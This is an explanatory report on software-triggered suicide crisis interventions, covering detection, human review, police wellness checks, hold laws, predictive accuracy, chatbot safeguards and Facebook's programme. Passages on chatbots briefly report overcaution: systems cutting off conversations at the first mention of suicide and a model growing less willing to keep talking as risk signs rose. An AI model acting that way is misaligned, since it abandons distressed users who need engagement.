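# Technology-Triggered Crisis Interventions: Evidence on Outcomes and Harms

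## What is a technology-triggered crisis intervention, and how could it do harm?

A technology-triggered crisis intervention is a response to an alarm from software, or from a remote service that uses software, that a person may be suicidal. The response can range from showing a helpline number on a screen to sending police officers into a home. Social media companies scan posts for signs of suicidal intent, schools run monitoring programs on pupils' devices, and crisis lines counsel people by phone and text. Chatbot developers began intervening later. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, knew of no chatbot company that was passing self-harm cases to the police as of February 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users choose a friend or relative to be alerted.

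These interventions are meant to prevent deaths, but they can also injure, frighten or impoverish the people they reach. Deciding not to intervene can end in a death that an intervention might have prevented.

### One message through the chain

Dana is invented, but most of the procedures in this example are real. She is 26, rents a room in a shared house in California and works shifts in a warehouse. Shortly before midnight, she posts to her friends on a social platform: "I'm done. You'd all be better off without me."

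**Detection.** Software first determines whether to flag the post. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes pattern-recognition technology that looks for phrases in posts and for comments of concern. It has Dana's words and her friends' replies, but not her medical history. In the law review article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks (2019) pointed out that Facebook's engineers had trained their system on posts that users reported and on what reviewers then decided, so it may have learned to predict which posts worry people rather than which people are in danger. Such software can flag an exaggeration and miss a real goodbye in unfamiliar wording. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

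**Human review.** A member of the platform's staff now decides whether Dana is at imminent risk. The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis line, defines that term in its policy guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*. Staff must believe, from the information they have gathered, that the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Counsellors at 988 must ask everyone about thoughts of suicide in the past few days and about any self-harm that day. A platform reviewer usually has to judge intent without a conversation, using only the post and whatever surrounds it. Qualified reviewers would disagree about whether to act on Dana's post.

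**Escalation.** Suppose the reviewer contacts the emergency services near Dana's apparent location. When Marks asked Facebook what criteria its staff used before contacting police, a spokeswoman described their training and backgrounds but gave no criteria beyond "signals of potential imminent risk". The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* is more explicit. Counsellors must consider every less invasive option first, but they must request emergency services, with or without consent, if a person at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. Sending help without the person's consent is called involuntary dispatch. Information is lost at this stage because the dispatcher hears a summary of the post and the officers hear a summary of that. The address may also be out of date.

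Two officers arrive at one in the morning for a wellness check, knowing only Dana's name, her address and the word "suicidal". She will tell them she is fine if she is safe and embarrassed, and probably also if she is in danger and afraid of hospital. Marks describes a case in Ohio in which police visited a woman after a warning from Facebook. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officers told her they would take her to hospital against her will if she refused to go. Officers can also make the opposite mistake, by accepting a false denial and leaving.

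**The decision to hospitalize.** A clinician who has never met Dana examines her and hears her account and the officers'. Sending her home may leave her alone when she is most at risk. Keeping her may get her treatment, or it may add a frightening confinement to the problems she already had. There is a large, separate body of research on whether involuntary hospitalization prevents suicide, and its findings are disputed.

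In the months after the intervention, Dana may begin treatment she would never have sought. She may also face a hospital bill and missed shifts, and stop telling anyone how she feels. The platform will probably never learn which of these happened. Facebook's spokeswoman told Marks that the company mostly did not know how its wellness checks turned out, because first responders usually keep that information confidential. So the people who set the threshold for an alarm have little information about outcomes to help them correct it.

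### How an emergency hold works in law

Entering a home and detaining the person inside are separate legal acts, and each has its own test.

The State of California's *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* lets a police officer, a designated member of a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who travel to the person) or certain facility staff take someone into custody. They need probable cause to believe that, because of a mental health disorder, the person is a danger to themselves or others, or is gravely disabled. The danger need not be imminent. The hold lasts up to 72 hours from detention, and facility staff must consider whether they could treat the person properly without it. Whoever detains the person must explain that it is not a criminal arrest. Anyone the facility holds for longer has a right to a lawyer and a hearing before a judge. A person who knowingly gives a false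 statement as grounds for a hold is liable in a civil action, but this liability would not obviously extend to an honest report based on a mistaken software flag.

The constitutional rule on entering homes requires more immediate danger. In *Case v. Montana*, decided in January 2026, the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that officers may enter without a warrant if they have "an objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that someone inside is badly hurt or about to be, and it declined to require probable cause. According to the *Case v. Montana Summary* from IMLA, an association of local government lawyers, a woman told police that she feared her boyfriend, William Case, was suicidal. Officers went in through an unlocked door, Case jumped out apparently holding a weapon, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. The warning in that case came from someone who knew him. Marks had argued in 2019 that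 an opaque prediction of unpublished accuracy is too weak a basis for entering a home without a warrant.

In England and Wales, police powers to detain someone in a mental health crisis depend on whether the person is in a home. Under section 136 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, a constable may remove someone who appears to have a mental disorder and to be "in immediate need of care or control" to a place of safety, such as a hospital. The constable must first consult a doctor, nurse or approved mental health professional where practicable. Detention lasts up to 24 hours and can sometimes be extended. But the power does not apply in a house, flat or room where anyone lives. For a person at home, according to College of Policing's *Mental health* (2016) guidance, police need either a magistrate's warrant, which they carry out with a doctor and a mental health professional, or a genuine belief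 that life is imminently at risk. The guidance cites a 2010 ruling that concern for someone's welfare is "altogether too low a threshold". If Dana had posted from a rented room in Leeds, officers who came to her door after the same alert would have had less power to detain her.

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 will stop police from using cells as places of safety, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). But Rethink Mental Illness reported in August 2026 that the main changes would be phased in over ten years (*Section 136 of the Mental Health Act*, 2026).

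Police respond more often to what people say than to what they have done. *Police involvement, characteristics and outcomes of place of safety referrals* examined the forms for 234 detentions under the equivalent Scottish law in the Highlands. About 73% of the people detained had voiced suicidal thoughts, and 7% had attempted suicide. Friends or relatives raised the alarm in 26% of cases, and the people detained had contacted the police themselves in 23%. Software that reads what people write adds a new source of alarms to a system that already responds mainly to people's statements.

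### From a helpline number to a police visit

Most alarms do not have to involve the police. Responses differ in who learns about the person's distress and whether the person can refuse.

| Response | Who learns of the alarm | Can the person refuse? | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | Nobody new | Yes, by ignoring it | An interruption |
| Offering a counsellor | A stranger, if the person accepts | Yes, at first | Some time and unease |
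| Alerting a chosen contact | One adult the person picked | Yes, by not enrolling or by removing the contact | Embarrassment, a strained friendship |
| Alerting a parent or school | Someone with authority over the person | Often not | Lost privacy, conflict at home or school |
| Sending police | Officers, perhaps hospital staff and neighbours | Not if the dispatch is involuntary | Forced entry, detention, injury |

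Alerting a contact the user has chosen is the newest of these interventions in chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation first. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript. Dana, by contrast, had not agreed to anything in advance, and nobody warned her before the knock.

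Alerts to parents rely more on the parent's authority than on the young person's choice. Meta notifies parents who use Instagram's supervision feature if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period, and OpenAI alerts parents to acute distress on linked teen accounts. Such an alert can bring help quickly, but it can also reach the person the teenager is afraid of. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide to how intrusive an intervention is, and a less reliable guide to how much harm it could do.

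Marks separates "soft-touch" responses, such as referral to a counselling centre, from "firm-hand" ones, such as wellness checks. The type of response affects how many false alarms are acceptable. Gregory Simon, a researcher who builds suicide prediction models from medical records, has compared false alarms to those of a car's blind-spot warning, which make the driver wait a moment and do little harm. Marks accepts this comparison for referrals but not for police visits. That seems right, because sending officers may require a much more accurate flag than showing a phone number does.

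A developer who chooses a gentle response also has limited control over where it ends, because one response can turn into another. A counsellor may decide to dispatch emergency services during a chat. A frightened friend may call the police, or may call 988, whose guide recommends that staff try to bring the person at risk into a three-way call.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by an attempt to help. The term comes from medicine, but help outside medicine can cause harm too. The article *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes "paradoxical effects", in which a programme increases the outcome it was meant to prevent. A crisis intervention would have a paradoxical effect if it left someone more suicidal.

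The most serious harm is death or injury. It can happen when responders arrive, as when William Case was shot, or later. *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), on the clinician's site Speaking of Suicide, warns that assaults happen in hospitals and that staff sometimes physically restrain patients.

Coercion is a harm even when nobody is physically hurt, because the person loses control of their body, home and time. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (2026) reviewed 291 qualitative studies of people who had been through involuntary admission and similar measures, and 279 of the studies reported at least one negative experience. Because this figure counts studies, it doesn't show what share of patients felt harmed. It also covers psychiatric coercion in general rather than cases that began with software. Some patients are glad of what happened. One participant in *Backed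 into a Corner* (2026), a study from British Columbia, doubted that they would have survived without being taken into hospital. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment* (2024) also found some accounts of relief and access to help, though fewer than accounts of trauma.

Material loss has the least evidence. A hospital stay can lead to a bill, lost wages or a missed rent payment. Marks adds that companies outside the health system could sell suicide risk scores to insurers, employers or landlords, and that a doctor who sees a "high risk" label might withhold pain medication the patient needs. Marks does not measure these risks.

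Discouraging people from seeking help is the furthest-reaching harm, since it affects people whom no system has ever flagged. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. If Dana's friends hear what happened after her post, they may not tell anyone about their own bad nights. A company that follows up only with the people it flagged would miss this harm.

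The opposite error is that nobody acts and the person dies. This can happen at any step in Dana's case: the software misses the post, the reviewer reads it as venting, the officers leave when nobody answers, or the hospital discharges her too soon. In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022), Vibrant, the organisation that runs 988, explains why it still acts without consent in some cases. It acknowledges the impact of involuntary hospitalization and the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk. But it argues that people are typically ambivalent about dying, and that someone who refuses help tonight may later want to have lived. That is a serious reason to intervene, but it doesn't establish which intervention to use.

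Inaction can also look like caution. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation at the first mention of suicide may in effect abandon a user in crisis, which may itself be harmful. Deaths after inaction are also easier to overlook. A shooting during a wellness check leads to an investigation and often a news story, whereas a missed message may sit in a log that nobody searches. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more people in danger but also sends responders to more people who are safe.

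### What a count of alerts cannot show

Companies and crisis services mostly publish counts of alerts sent, cases reviewed or visits made. Marks reports, for example, that Facebook had set off at least 3,500 wellness checks by late 2018. These counts measure a programme's activity but not outcomes, which are what happens to people afterwards: suicide attempts, deaths, injuries, whether they get care and whether they would ask for help again.

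Meta goes further, stating on its page that its alerts to first responders "have saved lives". This may well be true, but the page offers no figures or method to support it. An intervention saves a life only if the person would have died without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual once the intervention has happened.

Suppose a company's alerts lead to 10,000 police visits in a year, and 9,950 of the people visited are alive a year later. The programme saved a net 30 lives if 9,920 of them would have been alive without the visits, but it caused a net 10 deaths if 9,960 would have been. The company's records would look the same in both cases. Checking whether people improved after the visit doesn't help much either, because people tend to be flagged at their lowest point and many would have felt better within days anyway. Comparing them with people who weren't flagged makes the visits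 look worse than they were, since the flagged group was probably in more danger from the start.

The answer also depends on the alternative. A police visit might be better than doing nothing but worse than a call from a counsellor. The British Columbia study, for example, could not show whether its grateful patients had benefited from the compulsion or only from the treatment, which they might have accepted on other terms. A fair estimate requires comparing similar people who got different responses, ideally by random assignment, and including enough of them to detect a change in something as rare as suicide. The scoping review *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* concluded that large, well-designed studies are still needed to test whether Facebook's detection system can lower suicide rates.

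## How many flagged people are in danger?

Once software has flagged Dana's post, the chance that she is in danger depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of everyone screened who is in danger to begin with. Together they fix the positive predictive value (PPV):

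PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the correct flags. The part after it is all the flags, including false alarms.

In a general population of one million people, about 100 will die by suicide within a year. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicting suicide had an average sensitivity of 45% and an average specificity of 95%. Software with that accuracy would flag 45 of the 100 people who will die and miss the other 55. It would also flag 5% of the remaining 999,900 people, or almost 50,000, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

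Specificity would have to reach about 99.996%, with sensitivity unchanged, for half of those flags to be correct. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more of the people who go on to die.

The same software would do much better in a group where the outcome is common. Spittal and colleagues took the base rates used here from earlier research.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at 45% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
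|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 12.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 15.5% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 38.5% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 63.2% |

When a platform scans all its users, the base rates are those of the general population. What a person writes can raise the odds considerably, but the size of the increase depends on what the flag is supposed to detect.

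### Text, intent and later harm

Detection software can be designed to detect text about suicide, detect a present intention to die, or predict a later attempt or death. Developers often report success at detecting text about suicide, but the argument for sending someone to a person's door usually depends on predicting a later attempt or death.

*Distant Supervision for Mental Health Management in Social Media* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier built for volunteers who watch for suicidal comments on the Chinese platform Weibo. About 81% of the comments it marked as high-risk had the same label from psychology experts, and it found about 75% of the comments the experts considered high-risk. These figures measure agreement with the experts' opinions of the comments and don't show what later happened to the people who wrote them. Fewer than ten of the several thousand comments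 posted each day signal high risk, so precision in daily use could also be well below 81% if the test set held a larger share of such comments.

Intent is hard to infer from text. Discussing Facebook's system in Scientific American's *Can Facebook's Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* (2017), the psychologist Joseph Franklin pointed out that someone may write "kill myself" for many reasons, and that the text alone often doesn't show which one. Dana may have been saying goodbye or venting after a bad shift.

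Far more people seriously think about suicide than attempt it. *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* cites a US survey for 2020 in which over 12 million adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, over 3 million had made a plan and over 1 million had attempted it. Even if software flagged every adult with serious thoughts of suicide, and nobody else, roughly 11 in 12 of the people it flagged would not attempt suicide that year. They would still be in distress, and many might want help, which matters when choosing the response.

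### A worked example from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* (2025) put weekly users at roughly 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

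If users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the general-population rate in the table, there are 72,000 deaths a year, or about 1,400 in a week. Even if the 1.2 million people flagged by software included everyone who would die that week, only about 1 flagged person in 870 would die in that time.

The estimate for attempts depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. Fu and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of more than 20 attempts for each suicide. Exactly 20 would mean about 28,000 attempts a week, or 1 for every 43 flagged people. The 1.5% yearly rate of self-harm gives about 230,000 people a week, or 1 for every 5 flagged people, but self-harm includes injuries by people who did not intend to die.

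OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same 0.15%, 1.8 million people would show signs of planning or intent each week, and there would be about 2,100 deaths and about 42,000 attempts. The ratios stay the same because all three figures scale with the number of users.

Several assumptions hold this calculation up:

- ChatGPT's users have about the same suicide rate as the world's population. If their rate were twice as high, the ratio for deaths would be about 1 in 430.
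- Everyone who died in a given week had used ChatGPT that week and shown explicit signs. This is certainly too generous, since some people never tell a chatbot, so the true ratio is worse.
- The 0.15% still holds. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.
- Each account is one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that a study by the company itself acknowledges duplicate counting across accounts and devices.

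The 0.15% is also an estimate of how common these conversations are, and OpenAI's systems may send a quite different number of cases to human reviewers.

If everyone who would die in the coming year were among the 1.2 million people flagged in a single week, 6% of those flagged, or 1 in 17, would die within the year. That assumption can't be true either, but it gives an upper limit. The weekly ratio is more relevant to an emergency dispatch, which responds to danger over hours or days, while a longer period makes more sense for an offer of treatment.

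### What prediction studies have found

Researchers have known about the false-alarm problem for decades. In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published a prospective study of patients. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of the patients Pokorny rated as high-risk were false positives, meaning that they did not die by suicide. Most of the patients who did die by suicide had a low-risk rating.

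Larger datasets improved the ranking of patients, but most flagged patients were still false positives. Gregory Simon and colleagues built models from the records of US outpatients. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of later suicides. But within 90 days, only 5.4% of the patients in that group had attempted suicide and 0.26%, about 1 in 385, had died by it.

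In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 suicide prediction models covering more than 14 million people. Most models scored at least 0.80 on overall classification, but in most, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

A model can have high overall accuracy even when most of its flags are false alarms, because most of its correct answers concern people who were never in danger. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026), three models had accuracies of 95% to 96%, but they found only 30% to 34% of the adolescents with a suicide attempt, and 23% to 27% of their flags were correct. Those figures imply that fewer than 3 in 100 of the adolescents had made an attempt. A program that flagged nobody would therefore have been about 97% accurate, which is more accurate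 than any of the three models.

The 2025 meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning tools, covering 35 million records. The PPV for suicide was 6% at a yearly base rate of 0.7%, which is about seventy times the rate in the general population. The PPV for hospital-treated self-harm was 17% in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. Sensitivity in those cohorts was about 45%, so the tools classed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die as low-risk. Sensitivity for self-harm was higher in case-control studies, at 82%, but these often select equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, which makes a tool look more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic. The researchers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the tools were too inaccurate to screen patients or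 to decide who gets treatment.

Other researchers read similar evidence more hopefully. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that only 14 had been tested on new data. They rated every study that developed a model at high risk of bias. But they also identified five models that performed well on new data, and blamed much of the field's poor record on avoidable mistakes. Two members of that team, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), had earlier argued in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that critics rely too much on PPV. They recommended giving each patient a probability instead of a high-risk or low-risk label, and checking that these probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 2% of the people given a 2% risk have the outcome. Their criticism of crude labels is fair. Calibrated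 probabilities would let a company reserve intrusive responses for the few people with very high estimates, but someone would first have to show that a model can identify such people.

People in danger are easier to find in a clinic than on a platform. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) studied 602 young Chinese patients with depression, of whom 5% attempted suicide within 30 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 20% made an attempt. The study recorded only 30 attempts, so the 20% estimate is very uncertain, but it fits the pattern in the table.

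Nearly all this research used medical records and registries. A chatbot may lack a person's diagnosis but have a message they sent tonight describing a plan. That could make its short-term predictions better than any in the reviews, or it could make no difference. OpenAI's post doesn't compare its flags with later attempts or deaths.

### Tests of language models as detectors

Recent tests suggest language models are good at recognizing suicide risk in a conversation. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with risks that included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. A separate model graded the transcripts after the researchers checked its grading against clinicians' ratings. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, such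 as asking how immediate it was and what might protect the person, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Weaker models left out essential questions and sometimes missed the concern altogether. Giving models more time to reason didn't help on average.

These results are weak evidence about false alarms at scale. Only 40 of the 200 conversations involved no risk, whereas 99.85% of ChatGPT's weekly users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent. A model could handle all 40 correctly and still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% in wider use. Wrongly flagging even 1% of 1.2 billion users would affect 12 million people.

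Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, validated a narrower test called VERA-MH, in which simulated users have one of four levels of suicide risk and differ in how openly they disclose it. This variation is useful because a detector that catches only blunt statements will miss guarded people. But simulated users have no later outcomes to track. Vowels and colleagues state that their benchmark assesses the risk expressed in a conversation and does not predict a later attempt.

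Detection systems also miss cases in real conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that content it should have blocked had got through, usually because its classifier underestimated the content's severity. It has since developed summaries that carry safety context from one conversation to another, which might help its systems notice someone getting worse over several days. Nobody outside the company knows how many people in danger its systems still miss, and the company may not know either, because finding out would require following people they hadn't flagged.

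### What human review can add

Companies often try to reduce false alarms by having a person review the software's flags before any intervention. Reviewers can dismiss some false alarms, such as song lyrics, a novelist's research or a joke between friends, and they may notice a veiled goodbye that the software rated as mild.

Reviewers help less with predicting deaths. If they kept 80% of the people who would die that week and dismissed 90% of everyone else, they would improve the ratio from 1 in 870 to about 1 in 110. With 1.8 million people to review each week, they would still pass on about 180,000, and they would dismiss about 420 people who then died. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they often read the same words as the software and so tend to make the same mistakes.

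Trained clinicians disagree about such cases even with a full transcript and a shared scoring guide. When Vowels and colleagues asked six clinicians to rate the severity of suicide risk, two of them chose the same level only 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements across the ratings were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. Many policies on involuntary dispatch use that boundary as their threshold, so whether police come to Dana's door could depend on which clinician is on shift. OpenAI found agreement of 71% to 77% among its experts, but they were judging whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, not whether a person was in danger.

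Agreement between reviewers would not prove that they are accurate, since they can make the same mistake. Judging accuracy would require knowing how many of the people they escalate are in danger, and how many of the people they dismiss are in danger. OpenAI's post gives neither figure for its reviewers or its detection software. The company acknowledges only that it has to tolerate some false positives.

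The number of cases makes careful review harder. At five minutes each, reviewing 1.8 million cases a week would take 150,000 hours, the full-time work of about 3,750 people. A company can hire that many reviewers, shorten each review, or raise the threshold for flagging, which would miss more people in danger.

### When a false alarm costs little

A low PPV matters less when the response is mild, as Simon's blind-spot comparison suggests. Seyedsalehi and Fazel make the same argument. They cite an economic model of US primary care in which safety planning with follow-up phone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, or at least 0.8% would attempt it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 0.2% and 1.7%.

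The best-case figure for ChatGPT, 1 death per 870 flagged people, is about 0.11%, which is above the threshold for phone calls but below the one for therapy. The comparison is loose, because a clinic knows its patients and can reach them, and the model assumed effective interventions. Still, it shows that flags can be worth acting on even when more than 99% of them are wrong.

The possible benefit is also large. If software flagged everyone who was going to die and a response prevented one in ten of those deaths, it would save about 200 people a week among 1.2 billion users. If nobody responded because most flags are wrong, those people would die. But the response would reach about 8,700 people for each life it saved, so if it led to one death for every 8,700 people reached, it would save nobody on balance, even before counting injuries, detention or lost trust. Giving people a helpline number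 could plausibly lead to far fewer deaths than that, but the death rate from police visits has to be measured.

Mild responses may also do harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed replies from one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, contrary to good clinical practice. Judd, like Saltz and Leibowicz, warns that users may feel abandoned. The study measured the replies, not their effect on users, so this harm is plausible but unproven. Frequent false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop taking even correct warnings seriously.

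Some responses may not require predicting who is in danger. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment and effective aftercare, whatever their risk score. Nielssen and colleagues want mental health services to offer all patients an adequate standard of care. A chatbot could similarly ask about safety and continue the conversation whenever a user sounds distressed. But no company could send police to 1.8 million homes a week, so a developer who wants to use that response has to choose which users to send police to, and there is not yet a reliable way to do so.

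## What happened when social platforms and schools began raising alarms?

Companies and charities began raising alarms before anyone had a reliable way to choose which alarms to act on. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. People who signed up got an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that might signal despair. The people being watched had not agreed to this and could not tell it was happening. Critics objected that a stalker or an abusive former partner could use the alerts to learn when someone was most vulnerable. After a backlash, Samaritans withdrew the app within days, too soon for anyone to find out whether the alerts helped. MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015) recalled the backlash when Facebook was introducing its own tools.

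At that point, Facebook relied on friends to report worrying posts. A researcher interviewed by MPR News had found that young people increasingly reached out through social networks rather than helplines, and that people sought face-to-face help less as they became more depressed. These findings are a good reason to look for distress online, but she also wanted to know whether the people who received these offers of help saw them as "an overstep or violation".

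### How Facebook's system worked

After several people livestreamed their suicides in early 2017, Facebook expanded its prevention work and began using software to find posts that nobody had reported. Card, then a director of product management at Facebook, described the system in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018).

The engineers' main difficulty was that people exaggerate. Words such as "die" and "goodbye" appear constantly in harmless posts, and the early models sent too many of these posts to reviewers. The team had few real suicidal posts to train on, so they chose better harmless examples, using posts that worried users had reported and trained reviewers had then cleared. These posts, such as a joke about homework that had alarmed a friend, were more useful for training than ordinary ones such as holiday photos.

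The resulting system scored the text of a post and its comments for similarity to cases that reviewers had confirmed. It combined those scores with the time of day and day of the week in a random forest, a method that averages the results of many decision trees. The comments helped separate urgent cases from milder ones. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under posts that reviewers judged serious, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. Using comments probably works best for people whose friends are awake and paying attention. If nobody has replied when the system scores Dana's post, it can use only her words, the time and the day.

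The same reviewers handled posts flagged by software and posts reported by friends. If they thought someone was at risk, they could show the person helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend, or in serious cases call the emergency services. Software also sorted the reviewers' queue, marked the moments in a live video when comments surged, and found contact details for local responders. According to Rosen's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reports that the software moved up the queue reached local authorities twice as quickly as others, which could save the life of someone who has already begun an attempt.

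Facebook published three figures on its work with first responders during the program's first year. Rosen wrote in late 2017 that the company had worked with them on over 100 wellness checks in the previous month. By September 2018, Card put the total at over 1,000. Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped responders reach around 3,500 people in a year.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If Card's total was close to 1,000, cases would have had to grow by about 40 a day to reach 3,500 by November. More likely, "over 1,000" was a loose minimum or the company was counting different things. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, described the 3,500 as "reports" in an NPR story, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. According to that story, the number excluded wellness checks that began with a user's report. Zuckerberg had described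 the same number as people "who needed help", which assumes that every alert was correct. Brown (2019) noted in *Facebook Is Calling the Cops on Sad Users* that by February 2019 the company was speaking of "thousands" of wellness checks.

Card cites one suicide every 40 seconds worldwide, or almost 790,000 a year. Even if each of the programme's 3,500 alerts had prevented a death, that total would have fallen by less than 0.5%, too little to notice in national statistics. So the only way to learn whether the alerts worked was to look at the individual cases.

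### Four police reports

The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) examined four of those alerts using police reports that the newspaper obtained through freedom of information requests.

The clearest success was in Rock Hill, South Carolina, in May 2018. Two callers had told the police that a man was livestreaming a suicide attempt, but neither knew where he was. A Facebook employee described the trees and a street sign in the video and gave the police the coordinates of his phone. The man tried to flee, and officers took him to hospital. WCCB Charlotte's *Facebook & Suicide Prevention* reported that this was for an involuntary evaluation, and that the first officer to arrive thought the case had "a good ending". Facebook's contribution was to locate the man, since the callers had already reported the danger.

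In two other cases, Facebook called too late to help. A neighbouring force told police in Mashpee, Massachusetts, about a livestream just before 5:16 one morning in August 2017. They reached the man's home a few minutes later, but he had no pulse. Facebook called at 6:09, almost an hour after the first warning. In Macon, Georgia, a teenager survived, but officers had already found her at her home when Facebook called.

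In the fourth case, police took the Ohio woman to hospital despite her denial. She had written that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there. That makes the officer's decision easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether the hospital visit protected her, harmed her or made no difference.

Four reports are too few to estimate how often Facebook's alerts helped, and the newspaper did not say which of them began with software. The two late calls came before the expansion Rosen announced, so the company may have become faster since. Still, a man died in Mashpee while Facebook had access to the video, and a count of people reached would not include that failure.

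Facebook told The New York Times that, for privacy reasons, it did not track the outcomes of its calls to police. Its spokeswoman had given Marks a different explanation, that responders usually keep the information confidential. Privacy is a real concern, since few people would want a social media company looking into their hospital records. But Facebook could have asked police forces for totals without names, or invited users to answer a voluntary survey some weeks later.

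Privacy law also kept the scoring system out of the European Union by restricting the collection of health information. Elsewhere, users could avoid it only by not posting or by deleting their accounts. Europeans were therefore less likely to get help from Facebook if their friends missed a warning sign, but also less likely to be visited by police if they were only venting. Facebook's published figures don't allow a comparison between people in these two situations.

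Experts disagreed about how much Facebook should disclose. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, called the programme "black box medicine". John Draper, director of the national lifeline, praised Facebook as "way ahead of the pack", though the organisation that ran the lifeline had received money from the company. Davis argued that publishing too many details would let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason for keeping the scoring rules private, but not for withholding the number of wellness checks that found a real emergency, which MPR News reported Facebook also would not give.

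Part of the dispute was whether the programme counts as medicine. Marks argued that it does, because it scores a person's suicide risk and can lead to a compulsory psychiatric evaluation, and that regulators should therefore require evidence that it is safe and effective. Facebook disagreed, and in 2021 it added a note to Card's article saying that its algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition.

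Meta's suicide prevention page now includes no wellness check counts, error rates or outcomes, so the public has fewer figures on the programme than it had in 2018.

### From Meta to a police officer in Uttar Pradesh

Police in India publish more recent figures. Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state, has had an agreement with Meta since March 2022, according to NDTV. Meta alerts the state police when someone in Uttar Pradesh posts about suicide or self-harm on Facebook or Instagram.

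*Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026), an article for the Indian news site BOOM, follows several alerts. One reached the police Social Media Centre in Lucknow by email at 11:48 p.m. on 10 November 2025. It linked to a video that a 22-year-old man in Firozabad had posted minutes earlier.

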